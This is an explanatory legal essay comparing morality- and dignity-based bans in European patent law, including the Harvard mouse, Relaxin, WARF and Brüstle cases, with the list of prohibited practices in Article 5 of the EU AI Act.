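# Bans on Grounds of Morality and Human Dignity, and the AI Act's Prohibited Practices

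## Moral grounds for legal bans, and the AI Act's list

In many fields, the law forbids some activities, or denies them legal protection, because they offend morality, public order or human dignity. For example, the European Patent Office does not grant patents on processes for cloning human beings, French mayors have stopped shows in which customers threw a person with dwarfism, and the European Union bans most seal products from its market.

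A recent example is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which prohibits a short list of uses of AI throughout the Union. The official reason, given on the European Commission's *Recital 28* page, is that these practices are "particularly harmful and abusive" and "contradict Union values", including respect for human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. (A recital is a numbered statement of reasons at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles.) Hardly any case law on Article 5 exists yet, but courts and patent offices have been deciding disputes over similar, older bans for decades. Their decisions bear on how well bans made on moral grounds hold up when someone challenges them.

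### Ordre public, morality and dignity

Ordre public, a French term that English-language treaties leave untranslated, means the basic legal and social order that a state will not let private acts or rights undermine. Its near equivalents are "public order" and "public policy". Public morality means the standards of right and wrong that a community holds and that its law may invoke. The two terms often appear together, as in Article 27(2) of the TRIPS agreement, the intellectual property treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It lets member states exclude an invention from patenting if they need to prevent its commercial exploitation in their territory to protect ordre public or morality, which includes protecting life, health and the environment. But a state may not refuse the patent merely because its own law prohibits the exploitation. Otherwise, a government could escape its patent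 obligations simply by passing a ban.

TRIPS lets states choose whether to bar patents on moral grounds, but the European Patent Convention, under which the European Patent Office grants patents, requires them to be barred. Article 53(a), in the European Patent Office's *Chapter I* (2020), excludes inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to ordre public or morality, with much the same proviso as TRIPS.

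Neither treaty defines the two terms. A board of appeal of the European Patent Office (1995) defined them in case T 356/93, a dispute over herbicide-resistant plants. The board took ordre public to cover public security, the physical integrity of individuals as part of society, and the environment. It tied morality to the belief that some behaviour is right and some wrong, based on norms "deeply rooted in a particular culture", in this case European culture. An objection based on ordre public therefore depends largely on evidence of danger, while one based on morality depends on which norms Europeans share, which is harder to establish. The Convention's drafters had already recognised that "there was no European definition of morality", and left the interpretation to European institutions. The European Patent Office's *2.2.2 Assessment of an objection according to Article 53(a) EPC* (2019)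 summarises a later case, T 315/03, in which a board found that no single definition of morality based on, say, economic or religious principles was an accepted standard in European culture.

Human dignity, the worth of every person as a person, has a different standing. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The drafters' official explanations, on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* page, describe dignity as both a right in itself and "the real basis of fundamental rights". According to the explanations, nobody may therefore use another Charter right to harm a person's dignity, and the state must respect dignity even where it restricts a right. The explanations do not have the force of law, but they are a recognised aid to interpretation.

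National constitutions use the word "dignity" in more than one sense. Italy's guarantees citizens "equal social dignity", a claim to equal treatment, but it also forbids private enterprise to damage human dignity, which limits what businesses may do. The preamble to Ireland's couples dignity with individual freedom. The choice between these senses can decide a case. Someone who freely agrees to something others find degrading can appeal to dignity as freedom, while a state that wants to stop it can appeal to dignity as a limit.

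Recital 28 of the AI Act bases the prohibitions on Union values and Charter rights, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child, and does not mention "ordre public" or "morality". How far this makes Article 5 a moral ban is debatable. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, with requirements that grow stricter as risk rises and bans on practices whose risk to EU values is unacceptable. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) similarly says that nobody can use such AI without putting fundamental rights and Union values at risk. On this view, the ban rests on a prediction of harm, which evidence could in principle disprove. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, goes further on its *Prohibited practices* page, describing practices that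 "inherently violate fundamental rights and Union values". If a practice is inherently a violation, nobody needs to prove damage in a particular case. The recital supports both readings, since it calls the practices harmful and also contrary to Union values. Article 5 resembles the older moral bans more closely if its justification is those values rather than the harm.

### Three distinctions

Bans of this kind differ in how much the legislator settles in advance. A general clause uses an open term, such as "contrary to morality", and leaves a court or office to decide case by case what it covers. Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention is a general clause. An earlier edition of the European Patent Office's guidelines for examiners, in *4. Exceptions to patentability*, reserved it for "rare and extreme cases". Examiners were to object only if the public in general would probably find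 the invention so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable. The obvious example was anti-personnel mines.

An illustrative list consists of named examples under a general clause, to which interpreters may add others. Rule 28(1) of the Convention's implementing regulations, which follows the EU's Biotech Directive of 1998, has four items:

- processes for cloning human beings;
- processes for changing the human germ line, the cells that pass genes on to offspring;
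- industrial or commercial uses of human embryos;
- genetic changes to animals that are likely to make them suffer without substantial medical benefit, and the resulting animals.

The guidelines in the European Patent Office's *Chapter II* call this list "illustrative and non-exhaustive", so an invention outside its four items must still satisfy the general clause.

Article 5 of the AI Act is a closed list, so only the legislator can add to it. To ban AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, Parliament and the Council had to pass an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). No regulator could have added the ban by reasoning that such systems also contradict Union values. The wording of the list still has to be interpreted. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy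 think tank, reports that the European Commission interpreted Article 5 in its February 2025 guidelines as covering general-purpose AI systems, although the article does not single them out. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 5 covers.

A categorical ban forbids a kind of act whatever its benefits, while a balancing test weighs the act's harm or offence against its benefit. Rule 28(1) contains both, so a listed ban can take either form. The item on human cloning is categorical, and an applicant gains nothing by showing that the process would be useful. The item on animals requires the examiner to weigh the likely suffering against the likely medical benefit. Weighing can also apply under the general clause, Article 53(a). In case T 19/90, on genetically modified animals, a board of the European Patent Office made the decision under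 that clause depend mainly on weighing animal suffering and possible risks to the environment against the invention's usefulness to mankind. Once an invention falls under a listed item, however, an applicant cannot ask for a balancing test that the item does not contain. In case T 1553/22, which the European Patent Office's *2. Breaches of "ordre public" or morality* summarises, a board held that where an invention matches a listed example there is "no room for tests aimed at balancing" its risks against its benefit for mankind.

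Article 5 is also broadly categorical, though the conditions attached to some items reintroduce questions of proportion. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that applying it requires "a case-by-case assessment", which mostly means asking whether the facts fit the description of a prohibited practice rather than whether the system does more good than harm.

A categorical ban can itself be subject to weighing. Someone who loses under it can argue that it is disproportionate because it does not suit its aim, goes further than it needs to, or does more harm than good. In 2026, the EU legislators prepared for this argument in the recitals of the amending regulation. They accepted that the new prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and defended the interference as "closely tailored" and proportionate. They cited the Charter's article on dignity among the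 rights they were protecting, but did not treat it as a reason to skip the proportionality test.

Refusing a patent does not ban the invention. Under Article 28 of TRIPS, a patent on a product gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing it. Refusal withholds that right and leaves everyone, including the applicant, free to make the product as far as other laws allow. A patent is also not a licence to use the invention. The board in the herbicide case pointed out that owners may exploit an invention only within the limits of national law, and that assessing a technology's hazards is a task for regulators. The European Patent Office's guidelines do not treat a legal prohibition as decisive, for the practical reason that a company could still make the product under a European patent and export it to states that allow its use.

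The separation is less clear in world trade law. Porter (2010), in *Human Embryos, Patents and Global Trade*, asked whether a WTO member may refuse a patent on moral grounds while permitting the sale of the same product. The wording of Article 27(2) gives some reason to doubt it, because a state that lets companies sell a product will struggle to argue that preventing its exploitation is necessary. However, the article does not expressly require a ban to be in force. Under the European Convention, the 1995 board treated neither a prohibition nor a permission in the contracting states' national law as settling whether an invention is immoral.

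An applicant who loses a patent on moral grounds loses a monopoly but may otherwise carry on. Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, forbids conduct and punishes breaches with fines. Patent cases are therefore good evidence of how lists and definitions work in a dispute, but weaker evidence of whether a court will uphold a ban on conduct.

### The practices in Article 5

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it professionally. Article 5 can bind both. It prohibits practices and leaves the underlying technology lawful, a point on which the Future of Privacy Forum lays some weight. By the count in *EU AI Act Prohibited Practices* there are now ten of them. Stripped of conditions and exceptions, each concerns an AI system that fits one of these descriptions:

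- Point (a): the system manipulates or deceives people in a harmful way.
- Point (b): the system exploits people's vulnerabilities in a harmful way.
- Point (ba): the system generates or alters realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent.
- Point (bb): the system generates or alters child sexual abuse material.
- Point (c): the system scores people on their social behaviour or personal traits.
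- Point (d): the system predicts whether an individual will commit a crime.
- Point (e): the system builds facial recognition databases by collecting images of faces indiscriminately.
- Point (f): the system infers people's emotions at work or in education.
- Point (g): the system sorts people into sensitive categories, such as race or religion, on the basis of biometric data.
- Point (h): the system identifies people at a distance and in real time for the police.

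The eight original prohibitions, points (a) to (h), have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2025. The legislators intended this gap because they considered the risks too serious to wait for the enforcement system to be in place, and because the bans could already have an effect in other proceedings, such as civil lawsuits (recital 179, quoted in *Prohibited AI Practices*). Points (ba) and (bb) began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

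The maximum fine for any of the ten prohibited practices is EUR 35 million or 7% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

### Stability under litigation

Litigation can change a ban in several ways, and the ban's stability depends on which of them occurs. A court may annul the ban, for instance because the legislator had no power to pass it or because it restricts a right too far. Or the court may leave the ban in place but narrow it by reading its terms strictly. European patent boards start from the principle that exceptions to patentability should be read narrowly, but a board may also widen one. In T 1553/22, the board extended an exclusion from the human-animal chimeras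 (organisms that combine human and animal cells) named in the Biotech Directive to other chimeras for which the same reasons held.

Exceptions may also leave most of the conduct that prompted a ban lawful, even if the ban's wording survives every legal challenge. Or the authorities may not enforce the ban, so no court rules on what it means. For the ban's supporters, non-enforcement can be worse than annulment, because a legislator can often repair a rule that a court has struck down, while an unenforced rule may remain unchanged for years.

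By February 2026, a year after the first prohibitions in Article 5 took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Some member states were still dividing enforcement among their authorities. A bill that Ireland published that month split it among the central bank, the Workplace Relations Commission, the media regulator and the data protection authority.

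## The Harvard mouse and herbicide-resistant plants: judging morality case by case

The European Patent Office seldom invoked Article 53(a) before universities and companies began seeking patents on genetically modified organisms and human genes. From 1990, disputes over a mouse, a herbicide-resistant plant and a human gene forced it to decide what "contrary to ordre public or morality" meant, but it did not settle on a single test.

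### The Harvard mouse

In June 1985, Harvard College applied for a European patent on a method of making animals prone to cancer, and on the animals themselves. The method inserts an activated oncogene, a gene that promotes tumours, at an early embryonic stage, so that the animal and its offspring carry the gene in their cells. Researchers can use the animals to test suspected carcinogens and possible protection against tumours. Harvard's worked examples all used mice, but the claims, which define what a patent covers, extended to non-human mammals in general.

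The Office's examiners refused the application in 1989. They relied on a separate bar on patents for animal varieties and doubted that results in mice would carry over to all other animals. They also considered Article 53(a) but concluded that patent law was not suited to resolving the moral problems. A board of appeal set the refusal aside in the European Patent Office's *T 0019/90 (Onco-Mouse) of 03.10.1990* (1990) and found "compelling reasons" to consider the morality clause when someone inserts a cancer gene into an animal. It sent the case back for the examiners to weigh suffering and environmental risk against usefulness.

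The European Patent Office's *Grant of European patent No. 0 169 672 (Onco-mouse/Harvard)* (1992) explains how the examiners weighed the invention's benefits against animal suffering and environmental risk. They counted any contribution to treating cancer as a benefit because cancer is a frequent cause of death. They did not estimate how much the mice would suffer, but they accepted Harvard's point that researchers would need fewer of these animals than in conventional tests, and they found that cancer research could not yet do without animal models. They thought the environmental risk was low because trained staff would keep the animals in laboratories, so the animals could escape only through deliberate misuse or "blatant ignorance". The examiners concluded that the benefits outweighed the suffering and risk, and the patent took effect in May 1992. They stressed that the outcome might differ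 for another transgenic animal.

Animal protection societies, political groups, a church association and others filed seventeen oppositions. British groups told a press conference that patenting animals was simply wrong, and The Independent noted that they did not weigh benefit against suffering. The proceedings lasted until January 2003, when the Office's opposition division narrowed the claims from non-human mammals to rodents. Six opponents appealed the decision.

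### Why the claim to rodents failed and the claim to mice survived

The European Patent Office's *Decision of 6 July 2004* (2004), in the appeal T 315/03, gives the fullest account of how the weighing works. The board first rejected much of the opponents' case as irrelevant. It held that Article 53(a) concerns the publication or exploitation of an invention, so neither the morality of patenting animals nor the morality of creating the mouse mattered.

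By then the list that is now Rule 28(1) was in force, and the board applied its item on animals first. It asked three questions:

- Is the process likely to make the animals suffer?
- Is it likely to bring a substantial medical benefit?
- Do the suffering and the benefit arise in the same animals?

The board added the third question, which is not in the wording of the rule, because an applicant could otherwise claim both cats and lions after showing a benefit from cats alone. The test applies if any suffering, however minor, is likely. The benefit must be substantial, but it also need only be likely. The board judged suffering and benefit as of the filing or priority date, here June 1984, and admitted later evidence only if it concerned the position at that date.

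Harvard's claim to rodents failed on the third question. The animals were certain to suffer, because the method is meant to give them tumours. The claim covered squirrels, beavers and porcupines as well as mice. Harvard argued that a wider choice of species would free researchers from the limits of mouse physiology, but it had no evidence that any rodent except the mouse would contribute to cancer research. The claim therefore covered animals that would suffer for no demonstrated benefit.

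Harvard's fallback claim covered only mice. Harvard had actual results for these animals, including studies in which researchers used such mice to screen imaging agents for breast tumours and to test a therapy that delayed tumour growth. The claim still covered every species of mouse, but the board found the species so closely related that any of them could credibly serve as a cancer model, so the claim no longer included animals that would suffer without a likely medical benefit.

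The board then assessed the mouse claim under the general clause, using the broader test from T 19/90. Under this test, "usefulness to mankind" includes more than medicine. A sheep modified to grow more wool at the cost of its health would fail the listed item because it offers no medical benefit, however useful the wool. The broader test also lets opponents raise environmental risk, alternatives to using animals, and other moral arguments, if they bring evidence.

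The opponents in T 315/03 suggested cell cultures as an alternative but did not show that these worked as well. Harvard pointed out that only a living animal has a whole immune system to study. The board considered the danger from escaped mice barely more than hypothetical. It answered the argument that a patent would increase trade in modified animals by saying that a monopoly may well reduce their use, and it noted Harvard's remark that the invention had been "remarkably unprofitable".

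The board's handling of suffering is harder to defend. It first said that the T 19/90 test allows the degree of suffering to count. But when applying the test, it called findings about degrees of suffering distasteful and "effectively impossible", and added that the opponents had submitted no evidence on the point anyway. If any suffering counts equally, whatever its degree, the outcome depends almost entirely on the benefit, which falls short of the "careful weighing up" that T 19/90 called for.

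The European Patent Office's decision *T 0315/03 (Transgenic animals/HARVARD) of 06.07.2004* (2004) maintained the patent for mice only. By then, less than a year remained of the patent's twenty-year term, which runs from filing.

### Herbicide-resistant plants and unproven risk

Plant Genetic Systems held a patent on plants with an added gene that makes them resistant to a class of herbicides, so a farmer can spray a field and kill only the weeds. Greenpeace opposed the patent. The European Patent Office's *Decision of Technical Board of Appeal 3.3.4 dated 21 February 1995* (1995), known as T 356/93, is the source of the definitions of ordre public and morality given earlier. The board applied them by asking whether exploiting the invention would seriously prejudice the environment or depart from the "conventionally-accepted standards of conduct" of European culture.

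Greenpeace objected on moral grounds to the dominion over nature that genetic engineering gives humans. The board answered that genetic engineers and traditional breeders share the aim of improving a plant by giving it new genetic material, so genetic engineering is no more immoral than breeding. It would refuse a patent on a destructive use of the technique, but saw nothing wrong in growing crops and protecting them from weeds. The comparison with breeding does not fully meet the objection, which concerned the power humans gain rather than their aims. The board itself accepted that the new techniques allow changes that breeders could never make.

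Greenpeace submitted scientific papers warning that resistant crops might turn into weeds, pass their resistance to other plants or damage ecosystems. The patent's owners admitted that such events might occur to some extent. According to one paper, damage was unlikely but could be large. The board accepted that these hazards were possible but held that it could revoke the patent only if the threat was "sufficiently substantiated" when it made its decision. Greenpeace had also asked the board to weigh harms against benefits, as in T 19/90. The board declined because nobody had proved an actual disadvantage. It said that weighing was only one possible way to apply the clause, useful where some harm, such as animal suffering, definitely exists.

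This followed from the board's view that assessing hazards is a task for regulators. It accepted that the regulation of such crops might be inadequate, but held that this gave the Office no authority to step in. As the board noted, patent offices usually decide before anyone has completed safety tests, so an opponent must substantiate a threat when there is least evidence. A risk-based objection to a new technology will therefore rarely succeed under Article 53(a).

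According to the European Patent Office's *T 0356/93 (Plant cells) of 21.02.1995* (1995), the owners kept the patent only in a version without the claims to whole plants and seeds. They lost those claims under the separate bar on patenting plant varieties, which involves no moral judgement.

### Opinion polls as evidence of morality

In T 356/93, the board gave little weight to opinion polls as evidence of the moral norms that Europeans share. Greenpeace had cited a survey in which 82% of Swedish farmers opposed genetic engineering, and a Swiss poll in which 69% opposed patents on animals and plants. The board said that poll results can change quickly and depend on the questions and the sample. Farmers may answer according to their own interests, and a passing opinion need not reflect a norm "deeply rooted" in the culture. A relevant poll would have to ask about the particular invention,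 which the board thought hardly feasible.

In the Harvard appeal, opponents came close to meeting that last condition. A 1996 European Union poll had asked 16,000 people whether it was morally acceptable to develop genetically modified animals for laboratory research, "such as a mouse that has genes which cause it to develop cancer". About 48% said no and 41% said yes. The European Patent Office's board dismissed the result because the remaining 11% was larger than the gap between yes and no, and because the question combined a general issue with a specific one. It also dismissed a German poll of 500 people, 70% of whom had called patents on such animals morally reprehensible, because it showed the views of only 350 people.

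That last criticism is statistically mistaken. If the pollsters drew their 500 respondents at random, the margin of error is about four percentage points, and the result is some evidence of what Germans in general think. A better reason to discount the poll is that the pollsters asked about patenting, while the legal question is about exploitation.

The board instead inferred European norms from laws and established practice. European directives and national licensing rules protect laboratory animals but also permit experiments on them, so the board concluded that both concern for animals and their use in medical research belong to European culture. It treated legislation as evidence of morality, even though, under the clause, no national law can decide the question alone. This approach favours practices that are already legal and regulated, because an opponent who thinks that society has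 tolerated something wrong will find it hard to prove that from the society's own laws.

### A human gene and the abhorrence test

The third dispute concerned relaxin, a human hormone. The Howard Florey Institute in Australia had used tissue from pregnant women to isolate the genetic sequence for one form of the hormone, and had obtained a European patent. Members of the Green group in the European Parliament opposed the patent, arguing that using pregnancy for profit offended human dignity, that patents on human genes were a modern form of slavery in which companies bought women piece by piece, and that to grant them was to patent human life.

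The European Patent Office's *Decision of the opposition division dated 8 December 1994* (1995) rejected all three arguments. The division found that the women had consented to donate tissue during operations they needed anyway, that a patent on a gene gives its owner no rights over any person, and that DNA is a chemical substance rather than life. It agreed that the public would find the patent abhorrent if the opponents' description of it were true, but it rejected that description.

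The standard the division used mattered more for later cases. It applied the "so abhorrent" test from the Office's Guidelines for examiners, and read it as requiring an "overwhelming consensus". No such consensus existed on human genes. The European Parliament had voted to prohibit patents on them, while the Council of Ministers favoured allowing patents on isolated genes, and the division treated this disagreement as proof that opinion was unsettled. When the opponents asked for a referendum, the division replied that they bore the burden of proof, and that the Convention does not require public approval of an invention before the Office patents it.

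The opponents lost again on appeal, but on different grounds. In the European Patent Office's *T 0272/95 (Relaxin/HOWARD FLOREY INSTITUTE)* (2002), the board relied on the new biotechnology rules, which state that an element isolated from the human body, including a gene sequence, may be patentable. The board applied this legislative choice instead of asking whether anyone found the patent abhorrent. It also did not separately answer the opponents' argument that the women should have consented to the specific commercial use of their tissue.

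The abhorrence test nevertheless remains in the European Patent Office's Guidelines, under *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*. The stated purpose of the exclusion is to deny protection to inventions likely to cause riot, public disorder, or criminal or "other generally offensive behaviour".

### Illegal uses and possible abuses

The proviso in Article 53(a) narrows the clause further, because an opponent who points to a national ban must still show that exploiting the invention would offend ordre public or European morality.

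The risk of abuse does not rule out a patent either, provided people can also exploit the invention acceptably. The Guidelines cite case T 866/01 for this rule. The Office's Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles points of law for the other boards, once gave the example of an improved copying machine that someone could adapt to forge banknotes. The machine remains patentable because it has many legitimate uses.

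The position changes when the application presents the harmful use as the invention. The board in T 356/93 said that nobody may patent an invention "directed to" a misuse or destructive use. The rule makes sense for tools with many uses, and it will matter for AI inventions. It also helps applicants who describe only the respectable uses of a technology, because the examiner then has little to object to.

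### Three standards applied to one invention

The cases leave three standards in use: balancing (T 19/90), unacceptability under European norms of conduct (T 356/93) and abhorrence (the Guidelines and the Relaxin opposition). A hypothetical patent application shows how much they differ. Suppose a company seeks to patent a machine that force-feeds ducks more quickly, to fatten their livers for foie gras. The machine involves no genetic change, so the listed item on animals does not apply. Some European states allow force-feeding and others forbid it.

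Under the balancing test, the company would probably lose, because its opponents could prove that the birds suffer and it could offer only a cheaper delicacy in return. A real case suggests that the test can be strict even for medicines. *Rabbit skin extract* (2021), by the patent firm NLO, describes how a board upheld the refusal of a patent on a pharmaceutical preparation because its usefulness did not outweigh the suffering of the rabbits. Another firm, Mathys & Squire (2021), reports that the availability of alternative compounds was a key factor.

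Under the abhorrence test, the company would probably win. Many Europeans dislike force-feeding, but others openly sell and eat the product, so there is no overwhelming consensus that a patent would be inconceivable.

The outcome under the unacceptability standard is the hardest to predict. The Harvard board found that Europeans regard animals as sentient beings whom people should not "gratuitously" abuse. Opponents would call suffering for a delicacy gratuitous, and the company would reply that raising animals for food is as deeply rooted in European culture as any norm. Neither polls nor the conflicting national laws would settle the argument.

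If the fattened livers were the only source of a life-saving drug, the balancing test would tip towards a patent. If the opponents could show only that the birds might suffer, then on the reasoning in T 356/93 there would be nothing to weigh. Neither change would affect the result of the abhorrence test, which depends on the strength of public revulsion. However, the abhorrence test could rule out a patent on a highly beneficial invention that almost everyone found repugnant, whereas a pure balancing test might allow it.

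The choice of standard can therefore decide a case. The Harvard board required a balancing test for the genetic manipulation of animals, and the rabbit case extended that test to unmodified animals. For other subjects, the Guidelines refer examiners to the abhorrence standard, which is the most favourable to applicants.

### Examiners as judges of morals

Many writers think that patent offices should not make moral judgements at all. The philosopher Acosta (2024), in *On value-laden patents*, sets out their case before arguing against it. One objection is about competence, since examiners have technical training, and Raymond Spier found it "unusual" for a secular part of the administration to rule on morality. Another is about mandate, since a patent only lets its owner exclude others, and the decision whether anyone may use a technology belongs to legislators and regulators. Some of the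 Office's staff have shared these doubts, including the examiners who first refused Harvard's application.

The argument from mandate is legally weak. The contracting states put the morality clause in the Convention, and the boards in both T 19/90 and T 356/93 held that the Office may not ignore it. Acosta adds that most inventors can use their inventions without regulatory approval. A patent application also states what the invention is for, so an examiner has a definite use to assess.

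On competence, the boards reply that examiners do not give their own moral opinions. In T 315/03, the Harvard mouse appeal, an opponent complained that nobody had shown that the four members of the opposition division were representative of European society. The board replied that their personal views were irrelevant, because their task was to decide from the parties' evidence what conduct European society accepts. Courts make comparable findings about standards of conduct, so a tribunal is capable of the task. But the examiner then depends on what the parties submit, and the board complained repeatedly that the opponents in this case had submitted almost nothing.

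Sigrid Sterckx and Julian Cockbain, whom Acosta discusses, argue that the Office reduces ethics to sociology by defining morality as what a culture accepts, and never asks whether the conduct is right. This approach can frustrate examiners. Two Spanish patent examiners whom Acosta interviewed had moral objections to a system for derailing runaway trains before they reached a station, but felt they had to grant the patent. The example can also support the Office's approach. The system was meant to reduce the damage from a crash, reasonable people could disagree about it, and if examiners could act on their own objections, the outcome would depend on which examiner handled the application.

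Acosta proposes bringing bioethicists into patent offices. They could improve the evidence and arguments, especially where opponents are poorly funded. Under the present definition, though, they would still have to advise on what Europeans accept, and ethicists have no special authority on that question.

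## Patents on human embryos: a fixed list and the disputes over its definitions

Under a general clause, an examiner or a board has to decide what morality requires. In 1998, the EU's legislators decided this themselves for four kinds of biotechnological invention by listing them as unpatentable. Patent offices and courts then dealt with disputes over the wording of the item on human embryos for more than a decade. No court struck the item down, but the disputes changed what it covers.

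### Why the legislators added a list

The EU's first attempt at a directive on biotechnological patents failed in 1995, when the European Parliament rejected the text that its negotiators had agreed with the Council. The second attempt became *Directive 98/44/EC on the legal protection of biotechnological inventions* (1998), usually called the Biotech Directive. Its main purpose was commercial. The legislators feared that differences between national patent laws would grow and obstruct trade.

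Article 6(1) of the Directive contains the general clause on ordre public and morality. Article 6(2) adds four exclusions, on cloning, the human germ line, embryos and animal suffering. The European Patent Office's member states copied these exclusions in 1999 into what is now Rule 28(1). According to recital 38, the list was meant to give national courts and patent offices "a general guide" to interpreting the clause. The legislators may have thought a guide necessary because the Office's decisions of the early 1990s had used competing standards.

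The legislators justified the items differently. For cloning and germ-line changes, they relied on "a consensus within the Community". For uses of embryos, they claimed no consensus and wrote only that these "must also be excluded". Member states disagreed about how embryos could be used. British law allowed licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old, while German law made it a crime to use an embryo for anything except its own preservation.

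The European Patent Office's *Decision of the Enlarged Board of Appeal dated 25 November 2008* (2009) shows that the wording also changed late in the drafting. The first drafts had no item on embryos, and no later version defined "embryo". In 1996, the EU's Economic and Social Committee proposed adding an item, and in 1997 the Commission suggested barring patents on "methods in which human embryos are used". The Council changed this in 1998 to "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes". It also added recital 42, which keeps patents available for therapeutic or diagnostic inventions that are applied to the embryo and useful to it.

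### The Netherlands' challenge to the Directive

In October 1998, the Netherlands asked the EU Court of Justice to annul the Directive. It acted at the request of its parliament, where many opposed the genetic manipulation of plants and animals and patents that might encourage it. Italy and Norway supported the challenge. The Netherlands objected that the Directive allowed too many patents, so it was not challenging the moral exclusions.

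The European Patent Office's *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities* (2002) reproduces the ruling of 9 October 2001, in which the Court rejected all six Dutch arguments. One concerned the legislators' use of their power to harmonise national laws for the internal market (now Article 114 of the EU's main working treaty), which they later also used to ban seal products. The Netherlands said that national patent laws hardly differed, or differed only on secondary points. The Court replied that the EU may act to prevent likely future obstacles to trade, and that national laws already differed markedly on patents for plant varieties and for the human body. Italy argued that the Directive's real aim was to support industry and research, which required a different legal basis. The Court agreed that the Directive had this aim but held that it pursued the aim by removing differences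 between national laws, so harmonisation was its essential purpose.

The Netherlands also argued that terms such as "ordre public" were too vague and left national authorities to decide as they liked. The Court agreed that the general clause gives these authorities wide scope, but thought this necessary because they understand their own country's social and cultural context better than EU institutions do. It upheld the clause partly because their discretion has limits, including the four examples in Article 6(2).

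The Netherlands based its dignity argument on Article 5(2), which allows patents on elements isolated from the human body, such as genes. It argued that this reduced living human matter to a means to an end. The Court confirmed that it must check EU legislation against the right to human dignity, but found the Directive strict enough. Nobody can patent the human body, or a gene as it occurs in nature. An applicant must combine the natural element with a technical process that isolates or produces it for an industrial application. The Court considered the exclusions in Article 6 additional security and concluded that the body remains "unavailable and inalienable".

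Another complaint was that the Directive did not require anyone to verify a donor's consent. The Court replied that the Directive concerns only the grant of patents and does not cover the research beforehand or the use of products afterwards. The Directive mentions the donor's consent only in a recital, which leaves the details to national law.

### WARF: looking beyond the claims

The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation (WARF) applied for a European patent on cultures of primate embryonic stem cells. These cells can divide for more than a year and still develop into all the main types of tissue. WARF's inventor had been the first to isolate and culture human ones. The application described only one source for the human cells, an embryo that had not yet implanted in the womb, and extracting the cells destroyed it. WARF claimed the cell cultures but not the extraction.

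The Office's examiners refused the application in 2004. A board of appeal then referred the legal questions to the Enlarged Board of Appeal, where WARF argued that the exclusion did not apply, for several reasons:

- In medical usage, WARF said, an embryo is at least 14 days old. The Enlarged Board noted that German and British law defined embryos as existing from fertilisation or even slightly earlier. The legislators had presumably known this and chosen not to define the term, so the Board gave it no restrictive meaning.
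- The claims did not mention using embryos. The Board replied that the rule refers to "inventions" and not to claims, so an examiner must consider everything the application teaches about how to carry out the invention. Otherwise an applicant could avoid the exclusion by "clever and skilful drafting".
- Taking cells from an embryo to begin pioneering medical work was, according to WARF, not an industrial or commercial use. The Board answered that someone has to make a product before anyone can use it. Making the product is an ordinary way of exploiting a patent commercially, even if the maker intends to use it for research.
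- WARF said that the Council had narrowed the exclusion in 1998 by adding the words "for industrial or commercial purposes". The Board found that the Council had only wanted to protect inventions that benefit the embryo itself, and an embryo that the process destroys does not benefit.

The reply on the meaning of "embryo" is the least convincing of these. Legislators may leave a contested word undefined because they want it read broadly, or because they could not agree on a definition.

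Some outside parties asked the Enlarged Board to read the exclusion narrowly because stem cells could benefit humanity. The Office had weighed such benefits under the general clause in the Harvard mouse case, but the Enlarged Board refused to weigh them here. It also declined to consider whether it mattered that some European countries permitted the research. It said the legislators had decided and "there is no room for manoeuvre".

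The Board also held that it made no difference if scientists could later obtain such cells without destroying further embryos, for example from existing cell lines, because only the position at the filing date counts. A later discovery cannot repair an application that described no acceptable method when it was filed, and allowing it to do so could harm whoever made the discovery. The Board stressed that its ruling covered only products that could be obtained solely by destroying embryos, not stem cells in general.

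WARF had asked the Board to refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, warning that national courts might otherwise have to follow a different interpretation from the Office's. The Board held that it had no power to do so because the Office belongs to an international organisation that includes states outside the EU. The ethicist Sterckx and the patent attorney Cockbain, who criticise the Office's approach to morality elsewhere, thought the result correct (Sterckx and Cockbain, 2010).

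### Brüstle: one definition for the whole Union

The question reached the Court of Justice anyway, through a German case. Oliver Brüstle, a researcher at the University of Bonn, held a German patent filed in December 1997. It covered neural precursor cells, which are immature cells that can develop into nervous tissue, and methods of producing them from embryonic stem cells. Doctors had begun transplanting such cells into patients with Parkinson's disease, but took them from the brain tissue of human embryos. That source raised serious ethical questions and could not meet the demand, whereas Brüstle's method was meant to provide an almost unlimited supply.

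Greenpeace asked the German courts to annul the patent. The Federal Patent Court annulled it to the extent that it covered cells from human embryonic stem cells. On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice made a preliminary reference, a request for the EU Court to interpret EU law. It asked what "human embryo" means, whether the exclusion covers scientific research, and whether it applies when the claims do not mention embryos but the invention requires embryos to have been destroyed. *Opinion of Advocate General Bot* (Bot, 2011), the independent advice given to the Court before it ruled, noted that the Court was considering the exclusion for the first time.

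In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "human embryo" must have the same meaning throughout the EU. Otherwise, inventors would seek patents in the states with the narrowest definition, which would disrupt the internal market. The Court said that national authorities have wide discretion under the general clause but none over the items in Article 6(2). German patent law had tied the exclusion to the definition in Germany's embryo protection law, but a national definition could no longer determine what was excluded. By listing embryos, the legislators had transferred the power to define them from the member states to the Court.

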